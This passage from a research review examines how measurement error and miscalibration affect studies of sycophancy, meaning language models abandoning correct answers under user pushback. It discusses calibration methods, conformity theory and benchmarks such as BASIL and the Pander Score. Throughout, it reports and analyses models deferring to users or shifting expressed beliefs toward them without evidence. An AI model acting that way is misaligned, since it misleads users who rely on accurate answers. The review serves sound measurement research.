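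Stated confidence was a weaker guide to whether a model would keep its answer. On the logic questions, both GPT models gave every answer a confidence of 100, yet GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers and GPT-4-turbo changed 88%. On the causal questions, the models kept answers rated 95 or higher more often than lower-rated ones (93% against 77% for GPT-4o, 42% against 27% for GPT-4-turbo and 16% against 0% for Mistral). Only GPT-4o's difference was clearly larger than chance would produce.

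Those ratings came from separate sessions. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for a rating, left it in the conversation, and then asked the models to think again, the models changed their answers less often than when they got the same request without a rating. A visible rating can therefore affect the behavior it is meant to predict. With the rating visible, GPT-4o and Mistral kept 98% of their answers whatever confidence they had stated, so there were almost no changes for the ratings to predict. A request to think again is milder than an objection, and the study had no control for changes that would have happened without the request.

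*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the missing test, though the pressure comes from other models instead of a user. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered questions from MMLU-Pro and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers also recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter after writing its reasoning. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer, once without seeing the others' answers and once after seeing them.

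The copies changed 37% of their answers when shown no peer answers. The rate also depends on the control's wording. On another set of questions, models changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Of the answers that remained after the control, 960 changed to a peer's answer once the copy was shown it, and 1,687 never changed under any condition. Stated confidence had averaged 96.7 for the answers that changed and 97.4 for those that never did, and token probability had averaged 85.8% and 88.6%. Both measures were lower for the answers that changed, as expected, but the differences are only about 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations, so the measures barely help predict whether any single answer will change.

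Hao and colleagues then tried to predict which right answers a copy would abandon for a wrong one. Predictions based on the number of peers on each side had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for predictions based on features that did not describe the peers, including confidence. They also added terms that multiplied confidence by peer pressure, which would capture moderation, but the AUROC stayed at 0.793. This hints that moderation was not strong in this sample, although moderation can exist without improving how well a model ranks cases.

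Confidence may have predicted so little because the researchers kept only questions on which the five copies disagreed, which removed most of the questions GPT-4o was sure about. In a broader test, they used 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, and showed each model three anonymous peers who chose the same wrong answer and one who chose the right one. GPT-4o's initial confidence was 1.33 standard deviations lower for the right answers it abandoned than for those it kept, and for Qwen3-Plus the difference was 1.83. But the test had no comparison without the peers, so some of the less confident answers might have changed anyway.

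## How does miscalibration change the result?

Errors in a measure of uncertainty can hide a real link between uncertainty and switching answers, or make one appear where none exists. The effect depends on how large the errors are and which answers they affect.

Suppose a model gives 500 firm answers and 500 unsure ones. After pushback, it switches 10% of the firm answers and 50% of the unsure ones, a true gap of 40 percentage points. Researchers can't see which answers are firm, so they have to sort them using some measure. The table compares perfect sorting with an overconfident measure, which misclassifies 60% of the unsure answers as firm, and a noisy one, which misclassifies a random 30% of each group.

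| Measure | Switch rate, "certain" | Switch rate, "unsure" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Overconfident | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Noisy | 22% | 38% | 16 points |

The overconfident measure labels 300 unsure answers as certain, along with the 500 firm ones. Half of those 300 switch, as do 50 of the firm answers, so 200 of the 800 answers labelled certain switch. The noisy measure mislabels 150 unsure answers as certain and 150 firm answers as unsure, which brings both groups' switch rates closer to the overall rate of 30%.

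Overconfidence most distorts claims that a model gives in despite being certain. The study would report a 25% switch rate for firm answers when the true rate is 10%. It would attribute 200 of the 300 switches (67%) to answers the model was certain of, when only 50 (17%) came from firm answers. Guo and colleagues could be making the same error when they call zero-entropy switches "pure sycophancy", because repeated samples can all agree on an answer that modest pressure would overturn.

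A no-pressure control doesn't correct the labels. If firm answers never changed without pressure and 20% of unsure ones did, the true effect of pressure would be 10 percentage points for firm answers and 30 for unsure ones, a difference of 20. The overconfident measure would give 17.5 and 30, a difference of only 12.5.

### A stretched scale

A measure can exaggerate confidence in every answer and still rank the answers correctly. This happens when a model's logits are all too large by the same factor. Dividing the logits by a temperature T corrects the exaggeration. Kumaran and colleagues did this for Gemma with T = 3.3.

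The stretching changes any slope a study estimates. If the log-odds of a switch fall by 0.5 for each unit of Gemma's raw lead, they fall by 1.65 for each unit of the calibrated lead. Both equations make the same predictions, so a steeper slope in one study than in another may only reflect a difference in units. Likewise, if the equation uses the lead as its measure, T changes the size of the moderation term, d, but not its sign.

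Miscalibration is a bigger problem for studies that use fixed cut-offs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, found that the best temperature for calibration ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. If a model chooses between two options and its answer leads by 6 logits, the raw probability is 99.8%. Dividing the lead by the temperature lowers this to 90% for OLMo and 66% for Llama. A study that used raw probabilities and called every answer above 90% "certain" would count this answer as certain for both models, although Llama would be expected to get about a third of such answers wrong.

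Moving a cut-off can also widen the gap. The overconfident measure in the example mislabeled 300 answers at random, but a stretched scale would mislabel the least unsure ones. Suppose those switch 40% of the time and the remaining 200 unsure answers switch 65%, which still averages 50%. The "certain" group then switches 21% of the time, and the gap is 44 points, slightly more than the true 40. The apparent rate of giving in despite certainty is still about twice the real one.

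Stretching also affects comparisons between a model and an ideal observer. On the raw, uncalibrated scale, Gemma's switching points in the advice experiments would be even further above the ideal ones, so Gemma would have looked more deferential than it was.

### Ratings that bunch near 100%

A study needs answers with different levels of uncertainty to find out whether uncertainty affects switching. Suppose the model in the example rates 980 of its 1,000 answers at 100 and only 20 lower, and that it is truly unsure of all 20. It switches on about 50% of those 20 and about 30% of the other 980. The estimated gap is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 43. The study would probably report no clear relationship, although the true gap is 40 points. It would also estimate that the model gives in 30% of the time when it is certain, although the true rate is 10%.

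Gemma 4's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was bunched about this tightly. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), GPT-5 nano gave nearly the same confidence to every item. But in tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, its average confidence differed between question sets, so bunching seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same rating, because every answer rated 100, for example, gets the same new value. A finer scale helps only if the extra levels reflect real differences between answers. In *The Score Granularity Gap*, a method called Subcal produced 228 distinct levels of confidence for GPT-4o mini but ranked items about as well as a coarser score.

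When a model's confidence ratings are bunched together, finding no link between uncertainty and giving in to pressure is weak evidence that uncertainty doesn't matter. To help readers avoid misreading such a result, a study can report how many answers received each rating and the smallest difference in the rate of giving in that it could have detected.

### Random error

Statisticians have studied random error in a predictor for a long time, much of it in research on diet, where people report what they ate with varying accuracy. In the simplest case, the error has nothing to do with the true value or the outcome. A straight-line slope then shrinks by the attenuation factor, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives as

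V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If E is half of V, the estimated slope is two-thirds of the true one. For logistic equations, like the one for switching, this is only an approximation, and it works when the effect or the error is fairly small. With two equal groups and an error rate e, the estimated gap is the true gap times 1 − 2e. In the example, e is 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16.

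Random error also affects the moderation term. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* looked at studies that measure an exposure with error and a gene without it. In a study of pushback, uncertainty would correspond to the exposure and pressure to the gene, since the researcher always knows whether the user objected. Without confounding, the interaction and the main effect of the exposure shrank by the same proportion. The standard errors also shrank, making the results look more precise, but the chance of detecting the interaction fell substantially. A small d can therefore come from weak moderation or a poor measure.

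Random error can also make one quantity look like two. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. This would happen even if both were noisy measures of the same underlying certainty. If each measure's error variance equaled the variance of that certainty, a linear regression on both would give each a third of the true effect. So the result alone doesn't show that models have two kinds of confidence.

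*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* argues that measurement error in a control variable does not always weaken associations, contrary to common belief. Suppose a model hedges more and switches answers more on hard questions, but hedging itself has no effect on switching. Adjusting for difficulty with a noisy score removes only part of difficulty's influence, and the rest shows up as an effect of hedging.

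### Error that depends on whether the answer changed

In *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, Keogh and White (2014) call error differential when it depends on the outcome. For example, an illness may change how a patient remembers their diet. Differential error can bias a result in either direction.

Confidence measured after the pushback is likely to have differential error, because the change of answer can affect the measurement. Suppose a model gives 500 firm answers and 500 unsure ones, and switches 30% of each, so uncertainty makes no difference. If confidence is measured only afterwards, and half of the firm answers that switched now look unsure, 75 switches move into the unsure group. The measured switch rate becomes 39% in the unsure group and 18% in the firm group, a 21-point gap caused entirely by measurement error.

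The gap could also shrink. If a model repeats the user's suggested words with high probability, it can look certain after switching even if it was unsure of its original answer. Measuring uncertainty before the pushback avoids both errors, as long as the measurement doesn't stay in the conversation and influence the reply.

### Error that differs between models or subjects

A measure may be accurate for one model and overconfident for another. Suppose two models both behave like the one in the example, but the measure sorts the first model's answers perfectly and is overconfident about the second's. The first would appear to give in on 10% of the answers it was certain of, and the second on 25%. The study would report a large difference in sycophancy between two models that respond to pressure in the same way. The error can also hide a difference, because the second model would look the same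 as one that really did switch 25% of the answers it was certain of.

Calibration error varies between models, and their ranking depends on the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, the ECE of likelihood before any pushback was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the science questions in SciQ, the figures were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.12, so Gemma had the largest error. On Natural Questions, a set based on web searches, Llama's ECE was 0.24, nearly four times as high as on TriviaQA.

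A model can therefore be well calibrated over a whole test and still have larger calibration errors in parts of it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured this on requests to voice assistants, grouped by scenario. For one system, Jev 1.13, the overall ECE was 0.020, but the median across scenarios was 0.039 and the worst was 0.077. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the measured ECE is higher in small groups even when calibration is perfect. With 30 requests and an accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points from chance alone. The differences in Zhang and colleagues' results are much larger.

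When a study combines questions from different subjects, calibration errors can even reverse the apparent link between a model's confidence and whether it switches answers. The mix of questions may have done this for Qwen 2.5-7B in Huang, Kwak and An's persuasion experiment.

### What recalibration can repair

Platt scaling is a common way to turn a raw score Z into a probability P that an answer is correct:

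log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β

A researcher fits α and β on answers already marked right or wrong. If Z is a lead in log-odds, α changes the spread of the scores and β shifts them all up or down. The formula is temperature scaling for two options when β = 0 and α = 1/T.

In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but did not change which errors could be detected from the scores. The benefit of sending the least confident cases to a human reviewer depended on how well confidence ranked errors below correct answers, and could not be inferred from ECE or overall accuracy.

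*proxymate* (2026) proves that such repairs can't improve a ranking. AUROC compares pairs of scores, and a formula that always gives a higher score a higher new value never reverses a pair. The proof also applies to pairs of one answer that switched and one that didn't. If a measure is poor at predicting which answers a model will abandon, no temperature will improve it, and the researcher needs a different measure. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) adds that AUROC can change if the formula gives different scores the same new value, as rounding does.

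There are two exceptions. With more than two options, dividing all the logits by T can change how answers to different questions rank by their top probability. Recalibrating each model separately can also change the order of answers in a combined sample. For example, suppose one answer has a logit lead of 6 and comes from a model that needs T = 9.0, while another has a lead of 4 and comes from a model that needs T = 2.7. Their raw probabilities are 99.8% and 98.2%, but their calibrated probabilities are 66% and 81%. A study that combines models should therefore calibrate each one before sorting their answers, or compare answers only within a model.

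The other common solution is to use only ranks. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and sampling agreement can take only a few values. For pushback, a researcher could compare the least confident half of a model's answers with the most confident half. This would recover the true gap in the 1,000-answer example if the measure were overconfident but ranked every unsure answer below every firm one. It wouldn't help with the noisy measure, which ranks some answers in the wrong order. Ranks also can't show whether a model gives in when it is 90% sure, because the most confident half could be answers held with 60% confidence.

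Correcting for random error requires repeated measurements. In the example, a second measure with the same error rate and independent errors would agree with the first on 58% of the answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher can use that figure to work out the error rate of 30%. Dividing the observed gap of 16 points by 1 − 2 × 0.3 then gives the true gap of 40 points.

For continuous scores, Keogh and White describe regression calibration. The researcher predicts a second measurement from the first to estimate the attenuation factor, then divides the observed slope by that factor. For sampling agreement, the two measurements could come from separate batches of samples from the language model, which would take little extra effort.

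Both corrections assume that the errors in the two measurements are independent. A model that states 95% for every answer will probably do so again when asked a second time, so its ratings will look perfectly reliable even if half the answers are wrong. Repeated samples have the same problem when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Keogh and White note that repeated measurements can't reveal a constant shift, a stretched scale or errors that recur in the same individual. They recommend trying a range of plausible values for these errors and reporting how much the result changes.

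### When the user suggests an answer

A correction fitted to ordinary questions may not work when the user takes a side. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this by adding suggested answers to the prompt. They used 3,900 reasoning and exam questions, along with 800 forecasting questions about unfinished conversations, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would end up satisfied.

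The simulated user gave no suggestion, gave one without saying how sure they were, or gave one and said they were about 20% or 80% sure. Some users were "calibrated", meaning they were right 20% of the time when they said 20% and 80% of the time when they said 80%. Others were uncalibrated and were right half the time, whatever confidence they stated. The suggestion came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer to abandon. These results therefore concern the model's confidence in an answer that the user may already have influenced.

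Sicilia and colleagues compared the confidence a model stated on a scale from 1 to 10, the token probability of its answer, and that probability when the prompt also asked for a confidence rating. They converted each measure into a probability with Platt scaling and evaluated it with the Brier score, where lower is better.

Surprisingly, Brier scores usually improved when users made suggestions. On the forecasting questions, the score for token probability fell from 0.286 to 0.186 when every suggestion was wrong and from 0.276 to 0.142 when every suggestion was right. The improvement was much smaller when 25% or 75% of suggestions were right. For stated confidence when 25% were right, the main table reports an improvement of 0.015, but the scores in the appendix imply a worsening of 0.008.

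Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions, but the improvement they found doesn't mean that the models' confidence became more informative. By their own explanation, the models followed the user so often that their accuracy became easier to predict. Average accuracy across the four models was about 56% without suggestions, 20% with wrong ones and 86% with right ones. With wrong suggestions, a constant forecast of 20% would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, better than the 0.186 from token probability.

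The constant forecast does better because Platt scaling applied one formula to prompts with and without suggestions. If wrong suggestions reduce accuracy from 56% to 20%, an estimate between the two will usually be too high for prompts with wrong suggestions and too low for prompts without suggestions. The scores for prompts without suggestions also depended on how often the user was right elsewhere in the data, although the models' answers to those prompts were the same.

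Hedged suggestions from calibrated users also worsened the Brier score, by 0.015 to 0.019 depending on the measure, while confident suggestions improved it by 0.001 to 0.010.

The researchers' solution is SyRoUP, short for Sycophancy-Robust Uncertainty Estimation through Platt Scaling. It adds the user's behavior to the formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u)

Here u indicates which of the four kinds of user behavior occurred. The γ₁ term gives each kind its own shift and the γ₂ term its own slope, so SyRoUP in effect fits four Platt curves. In a made-up example, an answer with a token probability of 0.5 might get a confidence of 58% when the user made no suggestion and 41% after a hedged suggestion.

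The table shows the percentage of the variance in correctness that each method explained on the forecasting questions. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting the average accuracy.

| Measure | Calibrated users: Platt → SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users: Platt → SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 2.1 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 1.9 |
| Token probability | −0.6 → 5.0 | −0.1 → 0.2 |
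| Token probability, with a rating requested | −0.2 → 1.4 | −0.4 → −0.7 |

SyRoUP helped mainly when the user's confidence was informative. In its best result in the table, it explained only 5% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across 20 random splits of the data. On the reasoning and exam questions, the share explained rose most when every suggestion was right, from 2.0% to 13.1%. Much of that gain may come just from knowing that the user made a suggestion, since the models' accuracy averaged about 84% with a right suggestion and 57% without one.

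SyRoUP uses data to estimate how accurate the model tends to be with a certain kind of user. It doesn't check whether a particular suggestion is right, so it would need new data if users became less reliable. A study of pushback should therefore calibrate confidence separately for each kind of user message.

### Calibration after the pushback

A model that is perfectly calibrated when it first answers can become badly calibrated one message later if the user persuades it to abandon correct answers and it is just as confident in the new ones.

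To detect this, Zhang and colleagues introduced ECE@T, which is ordinary ECE computed only on the answers from turn T. The table shows it for likelihood on TriviaQA, before and after one critical message. For the last column, they scored the second answer as if it were a direct reply to the original question, with the rest of the conversation removed. That column appears to cover the same questions, because other figures reported with it match for two of the three models.

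| Model | First answer | Second answer | Second answer, conversation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Llama was the best calibrated model before the pushback, but its calibration error increased the most afterward and ended up higher than Gemma's. Removing the conversation nearly eliminated the increase for all three models. The likelihoods therefore seem to become less calibrated largely because they depend on the transcript, which may already contain the answer or criticism of it. Scoring the answer without the transcript gives a better estimate of whether it is right, but does not measure how sure the model is under pressure.

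Likelihood can also rise while an answer goes from right to wrong. Across the three question sets, this happened in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which Llama's likelihood increased. A rise is therefore no evidence that the model has kept or found the right answer, though showing that it is a warning sign would require a comparison with conversations where likelihood fell. PARROT, by Çelebi and colleagues, reports a similar result for GPT-4. Its average probability for the expert's wrong answer rose sharply, and 54% of its answers went from right to wrong.

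To correct the miscalibration, Zhang and colleagues trained MTCal, the small neural network whose results for Qwen2.5-7B appeared earlier. They grouped each turn's answers by likelihood and trained the network to predict the accuracy of an answer's group from the model's hidden states. Over nine combinations of model and question set, MTCal's average ECE was 0.058 before pushback and 0.045 after, while Platt scaling's rose from 0.161 to 0.226. A version of MTCal trained on all turns together had an ECE of 0.098 over whole conversations but 0.152 on second answers, so a calibration check that includes later turns can still miss poor calibration at one of them.

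MTCal's training target has a drawback for studies of individual answers. It is the same for a right and a wrong answer from the same likelihood group, so the training rewards correct averages more than telling the two apart. The researchers also stopped each conversation when the model changed its answer, so the later turns include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

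The same team used MTCal's confidence in ConfChat, a method that combines the scores of possible answers from the first turn and the current turn. ConfChat made accuracy more stable under criticism. But the critical messages contained no good evidence, so the test doesn't show whether ConfChat would also make a model resist a valid correction.

Calibration is difficult over several turns even when nobody disagrees. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* gave models a series of hints and measured calibration with InfoECE, which groups answers by how far through the conversation they came and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. InfoECE was typically between 0.40 and 0.80 for stated confidence and P(True).

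InfoECE can miss miscalibration that ordinary ECE detects. For example, a model might be right half the time at a certain stage, and give half of its answers 90% confidence and the other half 10%, regardless of whether they are right. Its average confidence would be 50%, the same as its accuracy, so InfoECE would be zero, while ordinary ECE would be 0.40.

The researchers also proposed P(Sufficient), a model's estimate of the probability that the information so far is enough to establish that the answer is the only correct one. When Llama 3.1 70B had to guess a city, InfoECE was 0.05 for P(Sufficient) and 0.80 for P(True). An empty hint reduced P(Sufficient) from 0.14 to 0.03, whereas a useful one raised it to 0.28. But for Qwen2.5-72B, a useful hint lowered it from 0.65 to 0.52, and an empty one lowered it to 0.53. P(Sufficient) may suit studies of pushback, since an unsupported objection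 adds no information, but these experiments included no objections.

Calibration can also drift when the user only asks neutral follow-up questions. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that expected calibration error changed significantly over five turns for Claude and GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini, though its main test of confidence had only 15 observations per model. A study that attributes a change in calibration to pressure needs a neutral conversation of the same length for comparison.

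Good calibration does not show that a model will resist pressure. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to be sycophantic. Despite the paper's title, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.006, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.38). A model that is well calibrated before a user pushes back may also not be afterward, so a study that reports a model's confidence in its second answer has to check calibration on second answers given after the same kind of pushback.

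## When is it reasonable for an unsure model to give in?

It can be sensible for people to change their minds when someone disagrees with them if they were unsure. On one view, the same goes for language models. An unsure model that gives in is using another person's information, so giving in is a fault only when the model is certain. Guo and colleagues come close to this view when they reserve the name "pure sycophancy" for switches at zero entropy. On the opposing view, a bare objection contains almost no evidence, so giving in to it is a fault at any level of confidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsupported yielding" whenever a model abandons a right answer after an objection without evidence, however unsure the model was.

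The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the evidence in the user's message is. A rational model switches only if that evidence exceeds its answer's lead in log-odds, which was 1 in the Edinburgh example. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, "I think it's B" justifies a switch only if users are at least 2.7 times as likely to write it when Moscow is right as when Edinburgh is. Users who propose Moscow 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when Edinburgh is right would narrowly meet that standard.

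An objection that names no answer usually provides less information than one that does. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. On a question with two options, an objection lowers a confidence of 60% to 43%, so the model should switch. With four options, if the model gives its answer 40% and each of the others 20%, an objection brings all four to 25%, which gives the model no reason to switch. If a user objects to every answer, the objection provides no information, so even a tiny lead is a reason to keep the answer.

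An unsure model can therefore reasonably give in only when the user's message is informative, and few experiments on pushback establish how informative it is. In many experiments the user is always wrong by design, which the model can't know. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues for judging a change of answer by the support available when the model replies, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

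### Informational and normative conformity

Psychologists make a similar distinction about people. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), complained that most researchers applied the label "group influence" to quite different social factors. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about the world, while normative influence means going along with others to meet their expectations. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* (opentextbc.ca), informational influence normally changes what a person privately believes, and normative influence serves the goal of belonging to and being accepted by a group.

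Even with a good measure of uncertainty, switch rates can't distinguish a model that uses the user's information from one that tries to please the user. Suppose one model treats "I think it's B" as evidence worth 2 in log-odds, while another has learned to please users and adds 2 to the log-odds of whatever answer they prefer. Both models will give up exactly those answers that lead the user's answer by less than 2 in log-odds, so both will switch more often when unsure. A higher switch rate among unsure answers is therefore no evidence that the model was using the user's information.

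To tell sycophancy from reasonable updating, an experiment has to change something that affects only one of them, such as the reliability of the source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on exam questions they had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. They followed users more often than a neutral third party, but less often than a credible source. When the user and the credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

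These results fit informational influence, as does the earlier finding that it hardly mattered whether the user would see the reply. But in both versions of the audience test, the prompt told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please. And if training on human approval has made the model defer by habit, it may do so even when the user won't see the reply.

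Other studies find signs of normative influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more with names than without them, and five conformed more with evaluation. Five also showed informational conformity, so the same model can show both kinds.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) looked at cases where a model's private information and the public information exactly cancelled out, so a rational model would have no reason to prefer either. The models sided with their private information more often in a medical task with medium uncertainty and an investment task with low uncertainty, but less often in a legal task with high uncertainty. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence that uncertainty moderates "normative-like" conformity. However, the subject of the task changed along with the uncertainty, and a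 model that overrated public information would behave the same way without any pressure to fit in.

### The same switch, rational or irrational

Even when we know how reliable the source is, whether it is reasonable for the model to switch answers depends on which measure of its confidence we trust. In the earlier example with Gemma's T of 3.3, an answer with a logit lead of 3.3 had a raw probability of 96% and a calibrated probability of 73%. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time picks the other answer, switching is reasonable by the calibrated probability but not by the raw one.

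| Confidence before the advice | Confidence after it | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (raw) | 86% | Keep its answer |
| 73% (calibrated) | 40% | Switch |

If the model switches, a researcher who believes the raw figure will call it sycophantic, and one who believes the calibrated figure will call it rational. With this adviser and this temperature, they would disagree in this way about every answer with a lead between about 1.4 and 4.6.

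The calibrated figure is the better guide if the aim is to give users right answers. Suppose a model has 1,000 such answers and 73% are right. The adviser will dispute 216 of the wrong answers and 146 of the right ones, so switching every time gains a net 70 right answers. If 96% were right, the adviser would dispute 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones, and switching every time would lose a net 160.

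However, calibration doesn't justify every case of giving in. Kumaran and colleagues used calibrated confidence and still found that opposing advice had 2.58 times the effect on Gemma that it should have had. And a model that does base its decisions on the 96% figure would be inconsistent if it switched, even though switching was likely to help. Consistency is separate from whether confidence matches accuracy, so researchers have to choose which one to test.

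### Comparing a model with its own beliefs

*BASIL* tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with one another. The researchers prompt the model for four percentages: how likely an outcome is (the prior), how likely it is given some piece of evidence (the posterior), and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the posterior implied by the other three. If the prior is 50%, and the evidence is 60% likely if the outcome is true and 30% likely if it is false, the posterior should be 67%.

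BASIL compares the posteriors a model states in three versions of a prompt. One version contains no opinion, one adds a named third party's belief that the outcome will occur, and one adds the same belief from the user ("I believe"). The third-party version controls for whatever information an opinion contains. The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between versions. If a model states 67% with no opinion, 75% with the third party's and 80% with the user's, the log-odds rise by about 0.7 in total, of which only the last 0.3 is specific to the user. The normative measure is the change in the typical gap (the root mean square error) between the stated posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives.

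The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds when each model stated a percentage once, at temperature zero.

| Model | Third party's belief | Extra shift for the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
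| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurs when the opinion comes from someone other than the user, so a study without this control would make the model look about five times as sycophantic. The extra shift when the opinion is the user's is statistically significant in every model, but its size varies greatly. It would move GPT-4o mini from 50% to 52% and Llama 3.2 1B from 50% to 76%. Phi-4's log-odds shifts don't add up exactly, as they should if they all covered the same cases, so its columns may cover somewhat different ones.

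The control isn't perfect. The researchers suspect that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. If so, subtracting its effect also removes some sycophancy. A user might also know more about the matter than an unspecified stranger, which would make some of the extra shift reasonable.

A bigger problem is that the normative measure builds in the second view, that an opinion alone should change nothing, when the dispute is about whether that view is right. It compares the stated posterior with the same Bayesian posterior in all three versions, so it gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence. Any movement towards the user therefore counts as error unless it corrects another mistake.

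Its main result also follows largely from arithmetic. When the user's belief raised the stated posterior, the error grew if the posterior had already been too high (by 0.097 for GPT-4o mini) and shrank if it had been too low (by 0.104). Raising a figure that is already too high must increase the error, and raising one that is too low must reduce it unless the increase overshoots. The researchers reasonably describe the second case as right for the wrong reason.

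BASIL relies entirely on stated confidence. It correctly points out that a model's beliefs can be consistent without being calibrated, but the stated figures still have to represent what the model believes. If the model in the earlier example states a prior of 96%, and the evidence is twice as likely when the outcome is true, the posterior should be 98%. From a prior of 73%, it should be 84%. A stated posterior of 90% is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so the same push from the user would reduce the model's error in one case and increase it in the other.

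The results depend on how the researchers measure a model's beliefs. When they took five samples at a higher temperature instead of one answer at temperature zero, Mistral's total shift fell from 0.64 to 0.17 and Llama 3.2 1B's from 1.16 to 0.51. A third method, asking models how often they would call a statement true if asked ten times, gave much less consistent beliefs on average.

Calibration can't solve this within BASIL. BASIL calibrates the priors against known outcomes, then multiplies the odds of each posterior by the same factor that calibration applied to the odds of its prior. Calibrating the priors alone increased the Bayesian error, while adjusting both reduced it. But the joint adjustment moves the stated posterior and the Bayesian one by the same amount in log-odds, so the log-odds gap between them doesn't change. The gap shrinks in percentage points only when both move towards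 0% or 100%. For example, an increase of 1 in log-odds adds 23 percentage points starting from 50%, but only 6 starting from 90%.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent posteriors, which moved much of its deference from users to third parties. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Deference as a slope

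The Pander Score, by Botas and colleagues, measures deference in ordinary prose instead of requested percentages. For each claim, language models write 32 prompts from users with different attitudes, from skeptical to convinced. Two judge models then put a probability on the belief expressed in each prompt (v) and in the tested model's reply (c), using the betting question described earlier. The researchers fit a line for each claim:

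log-odds of c = α + β × log-odds of v

The intercept α represents how plausible the model finds the claim in general, and β is how closely its expressed belief follows the user's. The score is 100 times the average of β over all claims, with each claim weighted by its number of usable prompts. A model with a score of 28 that expresses 50% belief in a claim to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who seems 90% sure.

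Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 claims. They scored conversational prompts, where the user wants an answer, separately from instructions, where the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. The table shows six of the developers' flagship models.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
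| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models deferred more when given instructions. Following an instruction is often fine, as when a user wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only instructions where the truth of the claim clearly matters. In one illustration, a doctor says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge.

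The score treats zero as ideal, which again assumes that the user's attitude contains no information. That assumption is easier to defend here because the researchers chose claims about the world on which a user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, and they removed prompts that offered new evidence. The score therefore doesn't show what a model should do when users may have information that the model lacks, such as facts about their own work or town.

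Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also score well. Scores vary with the prompts too. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each test is a single exchange, so the model has no earlier answer to give up.

### Can a model learn to resist only bad reasons?

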